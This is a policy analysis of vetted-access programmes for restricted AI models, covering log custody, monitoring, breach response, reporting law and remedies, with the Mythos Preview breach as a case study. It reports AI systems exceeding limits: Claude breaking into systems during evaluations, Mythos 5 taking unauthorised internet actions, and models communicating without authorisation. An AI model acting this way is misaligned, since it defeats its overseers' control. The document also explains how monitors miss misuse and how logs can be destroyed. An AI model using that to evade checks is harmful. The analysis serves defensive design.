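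Under EFS, the security company receives a Safety Case with the category and three transcript identifiers. It checks its client list, finds that the retailer is not on it, and learns that the engineer was on holiday that week. It can then cancel the key within minutes. But if the alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody checks the queue until Monday, the intruder can keep using the key until then. Anthropic has its own alert during that time, but not the text that might lead it to intervene.

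With PSP, OpenAI might receive a signal that amounts to "offensive cyber activity, high severity" and could suspend access on Friday night without waiting for the security company. On Monday the company works out what happened and may show OpenAI some of the text to regain access. Under Private Retention the sequence is the same, except that the records are on OpenAI's infrastructure. This helps if the intruder has also broken into the company's cloud account, where they could delete any evidence stored there.

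Under Safety Retention, an OpenAI investigator could read the intruder's later flagged requests. If the company had zero data retention (ZDR) until then, OpenAI would have no text from the first three days.

Designs in which the customer holds the logs suit this kind of breach because the customer is a victim. It wants to find the intruder, and it knows its own clients and staff far better than the provider does. Anthropic's September threat report documented a similar pattern on a larger scale. An AI agent used against roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

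### When the suspect works for the customer

The same designs are weaker when an employee of the customer is responsible for the misuse. Companies do investigate their own staff, and many would do so honestly, but an approved security firm that reports misuse could lose its access and perhaps a client. The firm could easily claim instead that the activity was an authorised test, and a provider that cannot read the conversation would find that hard to dispute.

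The provider could ask the customer for evidence created before the alarm. If the customer had recorded the test's targets and dates in advance and given the provider a hash of that record, it could not later invent permission. The provider could also compare the customer's explanation with information it already has, such as sign-in times and network addresses.

The case is harder when the culprit is on the team that receives the alerts. This would be unlikely in most companies but is fairly probable in a vetted cyber programme, because the people with access to exploit tools often work in the security department, which usually handles alerts too. At a small penetration-testing firm, one person may do both jobs. A culprit who receives the alerts could close the case as a false alarm. They could also learn from the list of flagged transcripts which sessions the monitoring had caught, and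 so which methods had escaped it.

Customers can feed Safety Cases into the system that collects their other security alerts, which is convenient but lets the whole security team see them. It would be safer to send a copy to someone outside that team, such as in the legal department or internal audit, and to require that person's agreement before the customer closes a serious case. That person would need enough technical help to understand what they were approving. A firm too small to have an independent reader is poorly suited to holding its own logs at the most permissive tiers. The provider could offer it ordinary retention, or ask it to name an outside reviewer.

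Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers that take on this work pay their cloud providers to store, read and write the data. Turow expects these fees to be immaterial next to a customer's other cloud costs. Customers will probably spend more than these fees on wages for people who can tell an authorised exploit from a stolen one.

### Enforcement on a category and a severity

OpenAI can act quickly under PSP because it does not have to wait for the customer to answer. But the signal "offensive cyber activity, high severity" would describe both the intruder with the stolen key and an honest tester under contract to the same retailer. Daybreak Red exists to permit such testing, so for its members the signal is very weak evidence of guilt.

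The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would deal with false positives. This matters because many flagged users may be innocent. In the hypothetical programme described earlier, nearly two in five of the users flagged by both checks were innocent.

A wrongly accused customer may also have to choose between privacy and access. OpenAI describes sharing text for an appeal as voluntary, and formally it is. But if a bank can regain access only by showing OpenAI a conversation about an unrepaired flaw, its privacy protection lasts only until the first false alarm. The bank's lawyers may forbid the disclosure even though the text would clear the bank.

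Defenders of the design can reply that security teams have always worked from partial signals. A credit card company, for example, may block a payment abroad before it knows whether the cardholder is on holiday. Gogia similarly said that the field had relied on derived indicators for a generation, and that the difficulty with OpenAI's system was verification rather than feasibility. This is a good argument for a short block that the customer can lift by answering a question, but it does not justify expelling a member from the programme, because an expelled firm may lose work that it cannot recover.

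The provider could also receive a somewhat more detailed alert that still contained no text. The software could check whether the target was within the recorded scope, whether the network address was new, and whether the model had supplied an exploit. An alert such as "high severity, target not in scope, new address, exploit supplied" would be a much better reason to suspend a key. Each extra field reveals something about the customer, so the two sides should agree on the list in advance. Even the category alone can be sensitive, since a series of "biology, high severity" alerts from one drug company might suggest what it is developing.

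### Logs that the customer can delete

A customer that owns the storage account and the encryption keys can normally destroy the evidence, either by deleting the records or by destroying the keys, which makes the records unreadable. An administrator who is also the culprit could do this alone.

Reports conflict on how much control EFS customers have over data retention. In September, The Stack wrote that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. In November, Metz reported that Anthropic still requires them to keep prompts and responses for 30 days. The later report is the better guide to the beta, but the requirement does not by itself technically prevent customers from deleting the records sooner.

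Cloud storage can provide such a barrier. A customer can set it to block deletion until a fixed date, even by an administrator. This protects the records but not necessarily the key, so a second person should have to approve destroying it. The provider could also keep a hash of each record, which would reveal whether a record was missing or altered but could not be used to recover the text.

A customer who tried to destroy evidence by withdrawing the encryption key might alert the provider, because the monitoring software has to decrypt the records to scan them and would fail without the key. The provider could then pause access to the restricted capability until the scans worked again. It would have to allow for innocent causes, because companies change their keys regularly and sometimes get the settings wrong. A pause would stop any further misuse and encourage customers to fix the fault,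 but it could not show what the missing records had contained.

Under Private Retention, the customer does not administer the log storage, so a dishonest customer would find it harder to delete logs quietly than under full customer custody. Private Retention therefore seems a better fit for the highest tiers, at least for organisations whose rules allow it. It would be better still if OpenAI made clear who can decrypt the logs and on what grounds.

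### Cloud platforms

For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards in EFS, and the data stays within that company's environment. Anthropic says neither its staff nor the cloud company's can review the conversations. Support for Microsoft Foundry is planned but not yet available.

Which company is responsible for retained data depends on how the customer buys the model. Amazon keeps the data on Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it under the default rule on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that customers also reach through Amazon. After a breach, a victim's lawyer could therefore write to the wrong company and lose days of a 30-day log. A programme could prevent this by recording, for each member, which company stores the logs and which can preserve them.

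A cloud platform also runs the storage, and it can suspend the account or restore a backup without reading anything. A customer that wants protection against the platform as well as the AI company needs to find out where the encryption keys are kept, since keys in the platform's own service protect it less than keys held elsewhere.

### Auditors and proof of what the software does

A customer who accepts automated review has to trust that the software sends out only the agreed alert. When OpenAI announced PSP, The Next Web noted that nobody outside the company could yet check whether the system traced patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the text. A customer who relies on a written promise also has little way to check that it is kept.

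An auditor can test some of the limits on log access without reading clients' conversations. The auditor can sample entries from the reviewers' access log and ask for the flag or other reason behind each one. The auditor can also plant harmless test conversations that should set off the monitoring, then check that the right people receive the alert and that nobody opens the text. These tests would find careless practice but would be less likely to find a hidden access route that the provider had left out of the log.

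Confidential computing offers stronger evidence. It runs a program in an isolated part of the hardware that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In remote attestation, the hardware produces signed evidence of which program is running, and the customer can check it before releasing a key or any data. In a PSP-like system, the customer could confirm that only the approved monitoring program was reading its logs.

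The method also has practical problems. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among them in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Updates are difficult because attestation identifies one version of a program, but a provider has to change its monitoring whenever attackers find a way round it. Someone must check each new version, or an update could start sending prompt text along with the category. If that check takes a month, customers may be protected against the provider while the monitoring remains vulnerable to a known evasion.

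On 25 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company is testing a related system, Private Inference, with a closed group of customers. While PSP limits what OpenAI's staff can see of stored content, Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even during processing. If it works, OpenAI will depend even more on automated monitoring inside the protected hardware, because its staff will have no other view of what an admitted user is doing.

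### Courts and governments

A court or government agency can get a logged conversation only from someone who has it and can read it. Under the default arrangements, that is the provider or the cloud platform. Under Private Retention, it could be OpenAI, because its ban on human review has a legal exception.

If the customer holds the logs, the provider may have nothing useful to give investigators, who would then have to approach the customer. That works well if the customer is the victim, but if one of its executives is the suspect, an order to hand over the logs could warn that person. Investigators would need to have the stored logs preserved quickly, perhaps by going to the cloud company first, and might still obtain only encrypted records. If the customer is abroad, they may also need help from a foreign court, which adds further delay.

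A government can help decide who is admitted to a programme without having access to the logs. US officials helping Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access need information about the applicant, not its later conversations. This matters to foreign companies, which might accept an American security check but not American officials reading logs of tests on their power grid. A programme could keep admission and log access separate by stating which agencies may receive content, under what legal authority, and whether the member will be told.

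A provider may also go to the police on its own initiative. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports on cases from ChatGPT, where the company can read conversations, and points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for judging the number of referrals. A referral about a PSP customer would contain much less information. Unless the customer agreed to share the text, OpenAI could tell the police only who held the account, when the alert came, and that software had rated the activity a severe risk of a certain kind. An officer could use this to open an inquiry but would still have to get the conversation from the customer.

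## What should a provider do when it suspects a breach?

A provider usually has to act on the first day, based on a single alert or an external tip. Anthropic was in this position in April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview.

### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing on 7 April. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Their access is therefore hard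 to doubt, but a demonstration cannot show everything they had done with the model.

The extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* explain how the group reportedly gained access. One member had permission to use some of Anthropic's models for contract work evaluating them. The group then reached Mythos without having to steal the model, by guessing its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Details of that format had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup.

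Anthropic confirmed much less than the source claimed.

| Question | Anonymous source, through Bloomberg | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | Yes, regularly since 7 April | First, that it was investigating a report of this; by 28 April, that it had revoked the access |
| How did they get in? | A contract worker's access and a guess at the model's location | The report concerned a vendor's environment; no method confirmed |
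| How far did it go? | The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | No evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment or of any effect on its own systems |
| What did they do? | Simple tasks such as building websites; no cybersecurity prompts | No confirmation either way in late April |

According to CAL-CSIC's bulletin of 28 April, Anthropic said it had ended the access. Anthropic also reported no other concerns about access control, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about other unreleased models unless Anthropic had closed that route too or the source was exaggerating. The bulletin gives the number of people as three, but that figure comes from open-source reporting, not from Anthropic. It does not give the time the access ended or any finding about what the group had produced.

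The source's most reassuring claim was that nobody used Mythos for hacking, but the group had more reason to make that claim than any other. Anthropic could check it against the logs if they included traffic through the vendor's environment. *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) quotes Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, who thought it "a bit lucky" that the consequences were not serious. Other people with the same access might have had worse intentions.

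### Which control would have shown the use sooner?

According to the source, the group avoided cybersecurity prompts partly to keep Anthropic from noticing them. The evidence of a breach was the identity of the users, which a classifier that looks for exploits would not have detected from a request for a simple website.

The most direct control is a permission check for each model. If the system had refused every account that Anthropic had not approved for Mythos, the group's guess would not have given it access, and the refused requests would have alerted Anthropic on 7 April. The second-best control is to compare the accounts that used Mythos each day with the accounts allowed to use it. With about 50 organisations in the programme, one person could review the mismatches each morning. If the contract worker's account was not on the approved list, this check would have exposed it on 8 April,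 thirteen days before Bloomberg's report.

But the vendor may have had permission to use Mythos, since it evaluated models. In that case the account would have passed both checks. Anthropic would have needed signs that several people were sharing one worker's access, such as new devices, unfamiliar networks, or use outside the hours and tasks the vendor had assigned.

Decoys could have helped in either case. The Mercor breach was public before Anthropic released Mythos, so Anthropic could have expected people to try addresses in the leaked format. It could have put dummy models at a few plausible addresses. Almost nobody would have an honest reason to send requests to them, so an alarm from a decoy deserves much more attention than one from a topic classifier.

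Security experts criticised Anthropic for missing the group. Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that the company could log and track use of the model, so it should have been able to stop unauthorised access. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued that it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have excellent anomaly detection if the model were as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. He concluded that Anthropic was restricting Mythos mainly because it lacked computing capacity. That conclusion is weak, because a company can believe a model is dangerous and still guard it badly. The criticism of the monitoring is stronger, because two weeks of regular use by outsiders is a long time in a programme this small.

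Anthropic also had to monitor use by people it had never met. David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, guessed that thousands of people at the partner companies could use Mythos (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

### From the first alert to the review

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* outlines the company's response to AI safety incidents. Staff detect and triage an incident, investigate and contain it, address its root causes, hold a retrospective if needed, and report to the authorities where the law requires. The outline sets no time limits of its own. A vetted-access programme also needs more specific steps, because the provider may have to deal with a vendor, a customer and a victim at once.

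**Triage.** The provider first has to decide whether the report of a breach is credible, whether the unauthorised access still works and what the person using it could do with the model. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, staff, the press and regulators among its sources of alerts. In the Mythos case, the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so the matter was urgent whatever the group's intentions.

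A warning can also fail to reach the people in the company who could act on it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, cites OpenAI's admission that one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May but that nobody escalated its significance. The Office asks Anthropic for its rules on when staff must inform leadership, affected parties and the government. A simple rule would require staff to report any unexplained use of a restricted model to a duty officer within the hour, and allow that officer to suspend access without anyone else's approval.

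To contain a suspected breach, the provider should end active sessions and running agents, revoke every credential connected with the account, and then check that requests fail. Cancelling only the stolen key may not be enough, because an agent the thief has already launched may have its own session, and the thief may have created a second key.

If the suspected breach came through a vendor, the provider can cut off that vendor's access to the restricted models without interrupting its other work. Suspending the whole model is simpler, but it also disconnects defenders who may be in the middle of an emergency.

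Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder to identify them. This is riskier when the intruder has access to a model that writes exploits, since each extra hour may yield another exploit. If the provider needs time, it could quietly send the account's requests to a weaker model, much as OpenAI once did with suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex.

The provider should freeze the logs just before it ends the sessions, since this taklittle time and can be done without the suspect noticing. If it deleted logs after 30 days, the provider would have deleted the record of 7 April on 7 May, about two weeks after Bloomberg's report. The provider also has to ask everyone else who may hold part of the record to keep it, including the vendor, the cloud platform and the customer, if it stores the logs. Vendors may delete sign-in records much sooner than the provider does.

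Investigators then reconstruct what happened by listing what the person asked for, what the model supplied and what any agent did with it. Anthropic's search of its own test records shows how easily this can miss something. In July the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found the three break-ins it disclosed that month, all through the test environment of its partner Irregular.

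Anthropic's search missed some runs. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many to search and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, the company noticed another set of runs with internet access. That set included a fourth break-in, from January.

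Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and sent 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The design is sensible because the first stage looked for traces in the records instead of relying on staff's beliefs about which tests had been online. The second stage still used a model to judge other models' conduct, so people should check a sample of the transcripts it cleared.

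At least 182 days passed between the January incident and its discovery in August, so even logs kept for 180 days would have been missing its start.

**Notification.** The provider should warn likely victims as soon as it has something they can act on. OpenAI's framework collects information for the authorities from the investigation and the repair work. That suits a formal report, but a company under attack cannot wait that long. The first warning it receives may have to be incomplete, and the provider can correct it later, as Anthropic did when it added the fourth incident to its July account.

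**Recovery.** The provider issues new credentials, fixes the control that failed and restores access for honest users. It should test the fix by retrying the route used in the breach. After the Mythos breach, for instance, someone could have tried the same guess from an ordinary contractor account. Vendors should regain access one project at a time, with a named person responsible for each.

OpenAI holds a retrospective after an incident "if needed". A provider should always hold one after a breach of a restricted model, and someone outside the team that ran the programme should lead it. The team that designed the access controls will naturally look for an unusual mistake by a contractor, but it may be more useful to ask why one contractor's mistake was enough to cause a breach.

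### How the order changes with the kind of breach

When an admitted user is the suspect, the provider should save the evidence before the user learns of the investigation. Suppose a penetration tester seems to be attacking a rival of their client. The provider saves the prompts, the network addresses and the agreed scope as it stood that day. It then suspends access and calls someone at the customer who is not on the tester's team. If the attack is still running, the provider has to suspend access first, even if some evidence is lost.

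When an account is stolen, speed matters more than secrecy. The provider should cut off access and phone the owner on a number from the original application, because the thief may be reading the owner's email. The owner can then say which requests were theirs, which makes it much quicker to reconstruct what the thief did.

The Mythos case had features of both. Most of the group were outsiders, but one reportedly had genuine access through contract work. Anthropic would have needed the vendor's help to identify that person, while allowing for the possibility that others at the vendor were involved. Isolating the vendor before asking for its records would be reasonable there, as long as Anthropic simultaneously told the vendor to preserve them.

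If an agent has exceeded its instructions, somebody has to stop it and any other agents it has started. Ideally the provider pauses the machine instead of shutting it down, because temporary files may be the only record of what the agent did between its messages. The provider should then tell the owner of the affected system, who may not know that anything happened, and treat the user mainly as a witness.

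The provider should also look for the same fault elsewhere. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in evaluations built by one partner, where Claude was told that it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had given it access. Suspending one user would not have prevented the same fault in the next run. Better instructions may not be enough either. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

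The provider often cannot tell at first what kind of breach it faces. It can start by saving the logs, stopping the agents and pausing the restricted capability for that account, since these steps are easy to reverse, and leave the ordinary model available. A phone call to the customer will often clear up what kind it is.

### Why closing the account is not enough

After an ordinary data breach, the company can use its own files to work out whom to warn, because the people at risk are those whose records it held. When someone misuses a restricted model, the people at risk may have no connection with the provider. An exploit for a popular file-transfer program, for example, endangers everybody who runs that program. The exploit also keeps working after the provider closes the user's account.

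The provider therefore uses the list of outputs to work out whom to warn. If the intruder asked about a particular retailer's network, the retailer needs to know which systems are affected and what the weakness is, even if there is no sign of an attack yet. If the model found an unknown flaw in a product, the provider has to tell the maker.

Security researchers normally report a flaw through coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately and allow time for a fix, often 90 days, before they publish. This protects users as long as nobody hostile knows about the flaw. After a breach, somebody hostile may know about it, so the provider should tell the maker that an unauthorised person holds a working exploit and press for a temporary defence within days, such as having users switch off the vulnerable feature while the maker prepares a patch. The public warning should not contain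 enough detail to rebuild the exploit.

The maker may already be overwhelmed with vulnerability reports. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published in May, reported that the company and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. The maker needs to handle a report that arises from a breach before the others, and it can only do so if the provider explains why the report is urgent.

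Fortune (2026) similarly concluded from the Mythos breach that AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can respond. CAL-CSIC acknowledges that public bodies are particularly slow to respond because taking their systems down for repairs can interrupt services people depend on. For these bodies, a temporary defence may matter more than the patch.

Nobody can issue a patch for a biological protocol, but the provider could alert public-health and law-enforcement agencies, and ask companies that make synthetic DNA to watch for particular orders. It should send the protocol itself only to people who need it to assess the danger.

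Warnings can also do harm. A false one may lead a hospital to shut down a working system, and people learn to ignore frequent warnings. If the logs showed that the Mythos group had only built websites, Anthropic would have no targets to warn. If the logs were missing, it could not rule out exploits, and the honest thing would be to tell its partners that.

### What the law requires

The laws written for frontier AI set deadlines, but they mostly concern disasters or serious harm.

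| Rule | Who must hear | Deadline | Does it cover unauthorised use with no known harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Generally no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A state office for frontier AI | 72 hours | Probably not, as amended |
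| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Generally no |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | The same | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Contract terms | Whoever the contract names | As agreed | Yes, if the contract provides for it |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required developers since January 2026 to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The third is death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. The fourth is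 a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Mythos group used the model without taking its weights, and nobody reported an injury, so Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report the incident under the law's wording. It was still free to inform the state. CAL-CSIC's bulletin gives the state's channel for reports under the law.

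New York came closer to covering such a case. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, treated unauthorised use of a frontier model as a reportable incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. Later amendments brought the law's definitions close to California's. New York's reporting deadline is still shorter than California's, but this helps little if the definitions exclude the event.

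The EU's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable ones. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay": two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

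The five-day category is the closest fit for the Mythos case. But the Code's examples include theft of a model's weights, and it is unclear whether a few people using a model through a contractor's access would be serious enough to qualify. OpenAI uses its framework as both its public summary under the Code and its plan under SB 53, so its staff have to check one incident against several definitions. This is worth doing early, because the shortest deadline may pass before the investigation ends.

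All these deadlines start when the provider learns of the incident or of its model's role in it. A provider with poor monitoring may therefore have less to report than one with good monitoring, which gives providers a reason to monitor less.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. A vendor agreement could require the vendor to notify the provider within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that someone has shared or stolen access, even if no harm has resulted. It should also require the vendor to preserve its logs and to place the same duty on its subcontractors. The provider could promise its members the same notice if a breach exposed their prompts or involved a flaw in their products.

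Data protection law already works partly in this way. A company that processes personal data for a European customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer normally has 72 hours to inform the regulator. But these duties cover only personal data, so an unauthorised person who used a restricted model without seeing anybody's records would not trigger them.

### How laboratories report a missing pathogen

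American rules on dangerous pathogens are stricter. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold certain microbes and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service run the program.

A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify one of those agencies and the appropriate law-enforcement bodies. It then has seven calendar days to submit a written form. It must report even if it has already recovered the material or identified who was responsible. It must also immediately report a release that exposes a worker or escapes the main containment barriers, even if nobody falls ill.

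Laboratories handle smaller warning signs internally at first. Staff with access must immediately tell the laboratory's responsible official about a lost key or password, a suspicious person, or signs that someone has altered the inventory. The laboratory must also rehearse its response plan at least once a year. A provider could adopt both practices without any new law.

If Anthropic had been under an equivalent duty, it would have had to notify the authorities by 21 April, even with no known harm, and send a written account by 28 April. The government could then have asked about the vendor and perhaps checked whether another developer used the same one.

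The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can count its vials to see whether one is missing, but nothing disappears when an outsider uses a model. The only trace may be an odd sign-in among thousands. If providers had to report every such alarm immediately, most reports would be false alarms about honest testers. The government would also learn from the reports which companies were testing which systems, information that hostile states would like to steal.

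A narrower reporting trigger would avoid most of this. The duty to report could begin when a provider has good reason to believe that an unauthorised person or agent has used a restricted capability, and classifier alerts alone would not count. The first report could be confidential and short, stating which model was used, when the access began, how it was gained, whether it has been closed, and whether the logs survive. In the Mythos case, Anthropic could probably have provided most of this information within a week without disclosing any prompts.

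## What remedies should follow, and what protects a user wrongly cut off?

The steps a provider takes on the first day are meant to stop a suspected breach from getting worse. Once investigators know more, the provider has to decide whether to restore the user's access, and on what terms. It may also find that the user did nothing wrong.

### A scale of remedies

The remedy for the hospital's tester whose account reached the payment company's server should depend on how it happened. If the tester mistyped an address and stopped at once, a warning is probably enough. If the agent went there unprompted, the customer needs tighter agent settings, and punishing the tester would achieve little. If the tester attacked the company on purpose, they should lose access permanently, and if their employer told them to do it, the employer should permanently lose access too.

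| Remedy | Evidence it should require | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A record of a minor breach, such as work in the wrong workspace | Yes, by deleting it from the member's record |
| Return to default safeguards | Use of the restricted capability that the member cannot explain | Yes, quickly |
| Narrower scope | A confirmed action outside the agreed targets, dates or methods, even by mistake | Yes |
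| Suspension | Credible signs of serious misuse or a stolen account, with a risk that it is continuing | Access, yes; lost working time, no |
| Expulsion of a person | Clear proof of knowing misuse, after a chance to reply | Partly; a lost job may not come back |
| Expulsion of an organisation | Clear proof that managers ordered, hid or ignored misuse, or repeatedly left weak controls in place | Partly; innocent staff and clients also suffer |
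| Contract claim | Proof of the broken term and of the loss it caused | Mostly, by repayment |
| Referral to the authorities | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime or a danger to life | No; the provider can only send a correction |

The providers' terms allow much of this but let the providers decide how much evidence they need. An approval email from September 2026, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits access to the uses described in the application and reserves the right to "revoke or narrow adjustments to our safeguards". Under the current programme rules, Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw program access at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The October version did not mention violations, so members have gained a stated ground for these actions, but Anthropic alone decides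 whether it has been met.

For a red team, narrowing its scope could mean moving it down to Defense Access. Anthropic already gives applicants a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one, so this should be easy to arrange. On a Team plan, the customer could remove one person's access only by taking them off the plan.

According to OpenAI, someone who loses Daybreak approval keeps their ChatGPT account and existing chats. Most of the reasons it gives for losing individual approval concern eligibility, such as an unsuitable plan or a missing security key. The provider should record these lapses separately from misuse, because they are not evidence of dishonesty.

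Contract claims mostly concern organisations. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes a customer liable for everything its affiliates do through the shared account. A parent company could therefore owe OpenAI money for a subsidiary's misuse.

### Sanctions at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long given vetted researchers access to genetic and health data that it withholds from the public. Both the researcher and their institution sign the access agreement. If they break its terms, NIH can suspend or end access immediately, and it can extend the sanction to every controlled dataset the researcher uses. The institution must report unauthorised sharing or a security breach within 24 hours of identifying it.

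The institution's signature is the most useful part for AI providers to copy. It gives the university a reason to supervise its staff and report them early, because its own standing with NIH is also at risk. NIH has more influence over universities than an AI company does, since it funds many of them. But a provider can cut off a model at once, whereas NIH has to rely on researchers to destroy their copies of any data they have downloaded. Neither can easily recover what a user has already taken, whether that is exploits from a model or records copied from NIH.

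NIH's standard agreement does not specify which penalty follows which violation, so it offers little guidance on how severe a penalty should be. NIH has also withdrawn access for reasons other than misconduct. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access data. This was harsh on honest researchers there, but NIH knew where each institution was, so it could preserve access for everyone else. Anthropic was less well prepared when it received a similar order the following year.

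### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company received it at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and it took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

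Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited that risk in the letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

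The letter did not explain what had caused the concern, but Anthropic understood from officials that it was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

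Unauthorised access to restricted models was another reported reason for the order, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. If so, a few people who got into Mythos Preview in April contributed to every legitimate member losing access in June.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule concerns certain countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It also questions whether answering a prompt exports a model, since the user never sees the weights. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress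 that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June after his department reassessed the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. General access returned on 1 July.

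The suspension of Mythos interrupted defenders' work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers caught up. More than a hundred executives wrote to the government, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Gloster also warned that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

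The government cut off some of its own staff too. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a Defense One report on the National Security Agency (America's signals-intelligence service), relies on two anonymous sources. One said some analysts had learned they would lose Mythos. The other thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An official, quoted second-hand, said the agency's red teams had lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing.

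The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview. Some Glasswing members kept access to it and others lost it, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. European participants were among those affected. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that security teams that lost Mythos 5 turned to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### What a narrower response could have looked like

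The Amazon finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 members already had permission to do much of what those safeguards blocked, so the finding was poor evidence against those members. The fear of diversion did apply to Mythos, but the government could have dealt with it by asking who the members were and how they controlled access. It eventually did something close to this when it approved a list.

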